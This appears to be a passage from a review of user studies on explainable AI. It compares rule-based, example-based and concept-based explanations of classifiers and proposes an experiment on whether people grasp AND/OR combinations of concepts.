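| Naming the decisive factor | better (p < 0.001) | no clear difference (p = 0.796) | better (p < 0.001) |
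| Predicting the advice | no clear difference between the groups (p = 0.264) | – | – |
| Rating of one's own understanding | higher (p = 0.001) | no clear difference (p = 0.283) | no clear difference (p = 0.072) |
| Following the advice | more often (p = 0.049) | more often (p < 0.001) | no clear difference (p = 0.068) |
| Making the correct decision | no clear difference between the groups (p = 0.192) | – | – |

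Rules thus helped people recognise what the system had based its advice on, but did not help them predict the advice. One reason may be that the situations were too intuitive. Even without an explanation, people named the decisive factor almost 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. In conversations afterwards, most participants who had received either kind of explanation said they found it difficult to apply what they had learned to new situations.

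The paper misprints the F value for predicting the advice. It gives 14.816, the same value as for naming the factor, which is incompatible with the reported p-value of 0.264. An F value of about 1.4 would fit. The paper consistently describes the result as not significant, so the conclusion probably stands.

Rules also made people feel that they understood the system, but this feeling had almost no correlation (−0.007) with their actual understanding, measured by the number of correct predictions they made.

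In the second experiment, both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often without clearly improving their decisions. The evidence for this increase is much weaker for rules than for examples. The p-value for rules is just below the usual 0.05 limit, and van der Waa and colleagues obtained it after excluding a participant from the rules group who had followed the advice only a third of the time. They report that this exclusion affected the outcome. The difference between the rules and examples groups was not significant, so it is unclear whether examples persuade people more than rules do.

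With 15 people per group, the experiments could easily have missed moderate effects. The researchers also acknowledge that people may need more than 18 situations to infer a boundary from examples. Each explanation covered only one decision, so participants had to work out the system's general behaviour themselves. A global explanation would have given them all six rules at once, which might have improved their predictions.

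Every rule depended on a single factor, so the results don't show whether people would understand a combination, such as an AND or an OR, better from a formula or from examples.

Other comparisons also leave it unclear which format is better. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, lists one in which people trusted rules more than examples when they made decisions with the AI's help, but trusted examples more in proxy tasks, which are simplified substitutes for such decisions. Rules also took more mental effort in the proxy tasks. Performance did not differ significantly between the two formats. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that user studies often give inconsistent results.

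### What rules demand of their readers

Before people can apply a rule about beds and windows to a photograph, they have to find the beds and windows in it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this as the number of concepts grows. The 125 online participants had to work out which of four scene types a network had predicted for each of ten photographs.

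For each scene, some participants got a weighted sum of 8, 16 or 32 concepts as an explanation. They ticked the concepts they saw in the photograph, and the program calculated the scores. The others got ten example photographs for each scene instead.

| Explanation | Concepts in the photograph that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
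| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| 10 example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Concepts had at most a small advantage over examples, and they took more time. The comparison also favours concepts in one respect, because the last column for the concept groups shows the class that followed from the ticked concepts. It therefore leaves out any mistakes people might have made in weighing the evidence themselves.

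The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks would have led to the network's prediction. Someone who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%, so the errors in the concept groups all came from wrong ticks. A formula with AND would have the same problem. If people recognise each object that is present 71.7% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will recognise both objects in "bed AND window" only 51% of the time, and all the objects in a formula with three only 37% of the time.

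Participants were shown how many predictions were correctly explained with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts and asked which explanation they preferred, and 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend an upper limit of 32, although participants were much worse at recognizing concepts with 16 than with 8. Some published global explanations, such as VisionLogic's, are far longer.

The words in an explanation also depend on which labelled images researchers use to produce it. For the same network's bedroom class, one collection of images gave "bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind" as the top concepts, and another gave "bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes". A reader who saw only one list would have no reason to suspect that using different images could change it so much.

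Logical connectives can also confuse people. *RuleMatrix* (2018) tested a display of 20 rules extracted from a small neural network, each joining up to three conditions with AND. One participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule had to be true at the same time. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason to test whether people read a formula correctly before testing what they conclude from it.

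### A test of combination questions

None of these experiments asked people whether a network needs two concepts together or accepts either one. No published experiment seems to have asked this directly, although user studies are scattered across many papers and one could easily go unnoticed.

Several recent studies are about single concepts. In *FaCT* (2025), 38 people saw the ten images that most activated each concept and judged how interpretable the concept was. *Show and Tell* (2025) asked how far a set of images shared a theme. In *ConEx* (2026), participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and five candidate explanations, and described the concepts they recognised in one or two words. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) compared methods that label neurons with logical formulas, partly by how interpretable people found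 the results. However, a label can be easy to interpret even if the reader can't predict what happens when one of the objects disappears.

In one study from *Rules or Weights?* (2026), undergraduates used either rules or weights to predict a system's outputs, including what it would output if the input were different. With rules, they checked one attribute against its threshold and then moved to the next, which is how one follows an AND through a decision tree. Because the experimenters partly guided the participants, the paper describes their reasoning in this study but doesn't report how often they were right.

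A direct test could use four image classifiers that respond to a lamp and a rug. One requires both objects, one accepts either, one requires only the lamp and one only the rug. The class should have a neutral name such as "type A", because people already have opinions about what makes a bedroom. Each participant is assigned one classifier at random and gets one of the following:

- six prototypes, all of which show a lamp and a rug;
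- six contrasting photographs, two with both objects, two with only a lamp and two with only a rug, each with the classifier's answer;
- the formula;
- the formula and the six prototypes;
- no explanation.

The researcher then shows each participant a new photograph of a room with a lamp and a rug, which the classifier accepts, and then two versions of it, one without the lamp and one without the rug. The participant predicts whether the classifier will accept each version. The two answers show which of the four rules the participant has in mind. For example, a participant who answers no to both thinks that both objects are necessary, and one who answers yes to both thinks that either is enough. Someone who guesses, or always assumes that both are necessary, will get both answers right for a quarter of the classifiers on average.

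The six prototypes can be the same for all four classifiers, so the group that sees only these can't be expected to be right more than a quarter of the time either. Its answers are still useful because they show which rule people infer from typical photographs and how confident they are. If most of the group say that both objects are necessary, they are probably treating the prototypes as examples that a teacher chose. It is harder to predict whether people will do better with the formula or with the contrasting photographs. The formula gives the rule directly, but it requires people to understand AND and OR, and the photographs don't.

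The correct answers should come from running the classifier on the edited photographs, not from the formula, because otherwise people would get credit for repeating the formula's mistakes. A separate score for agreement with the formula would show whether a wrong answer came from the reader or the explanation. As with masking, the researcher should check that the editing itself doesn't change the classifier's answer.

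The groups would have to be much larger than those in the study by van der Waa and colleagues. If 75% of people given the formula got both answers right, compared with 60% of those shown contrasting photographs, the researcher would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Predicting outputs is still a proxy task, and the survey's example shows that the results may not carry over to real decisions. A study could also ask participants to choose which of two classifiers to use for a collection of rooms without rugs. Participants who understand that one classifier requires a rug should choose the other.
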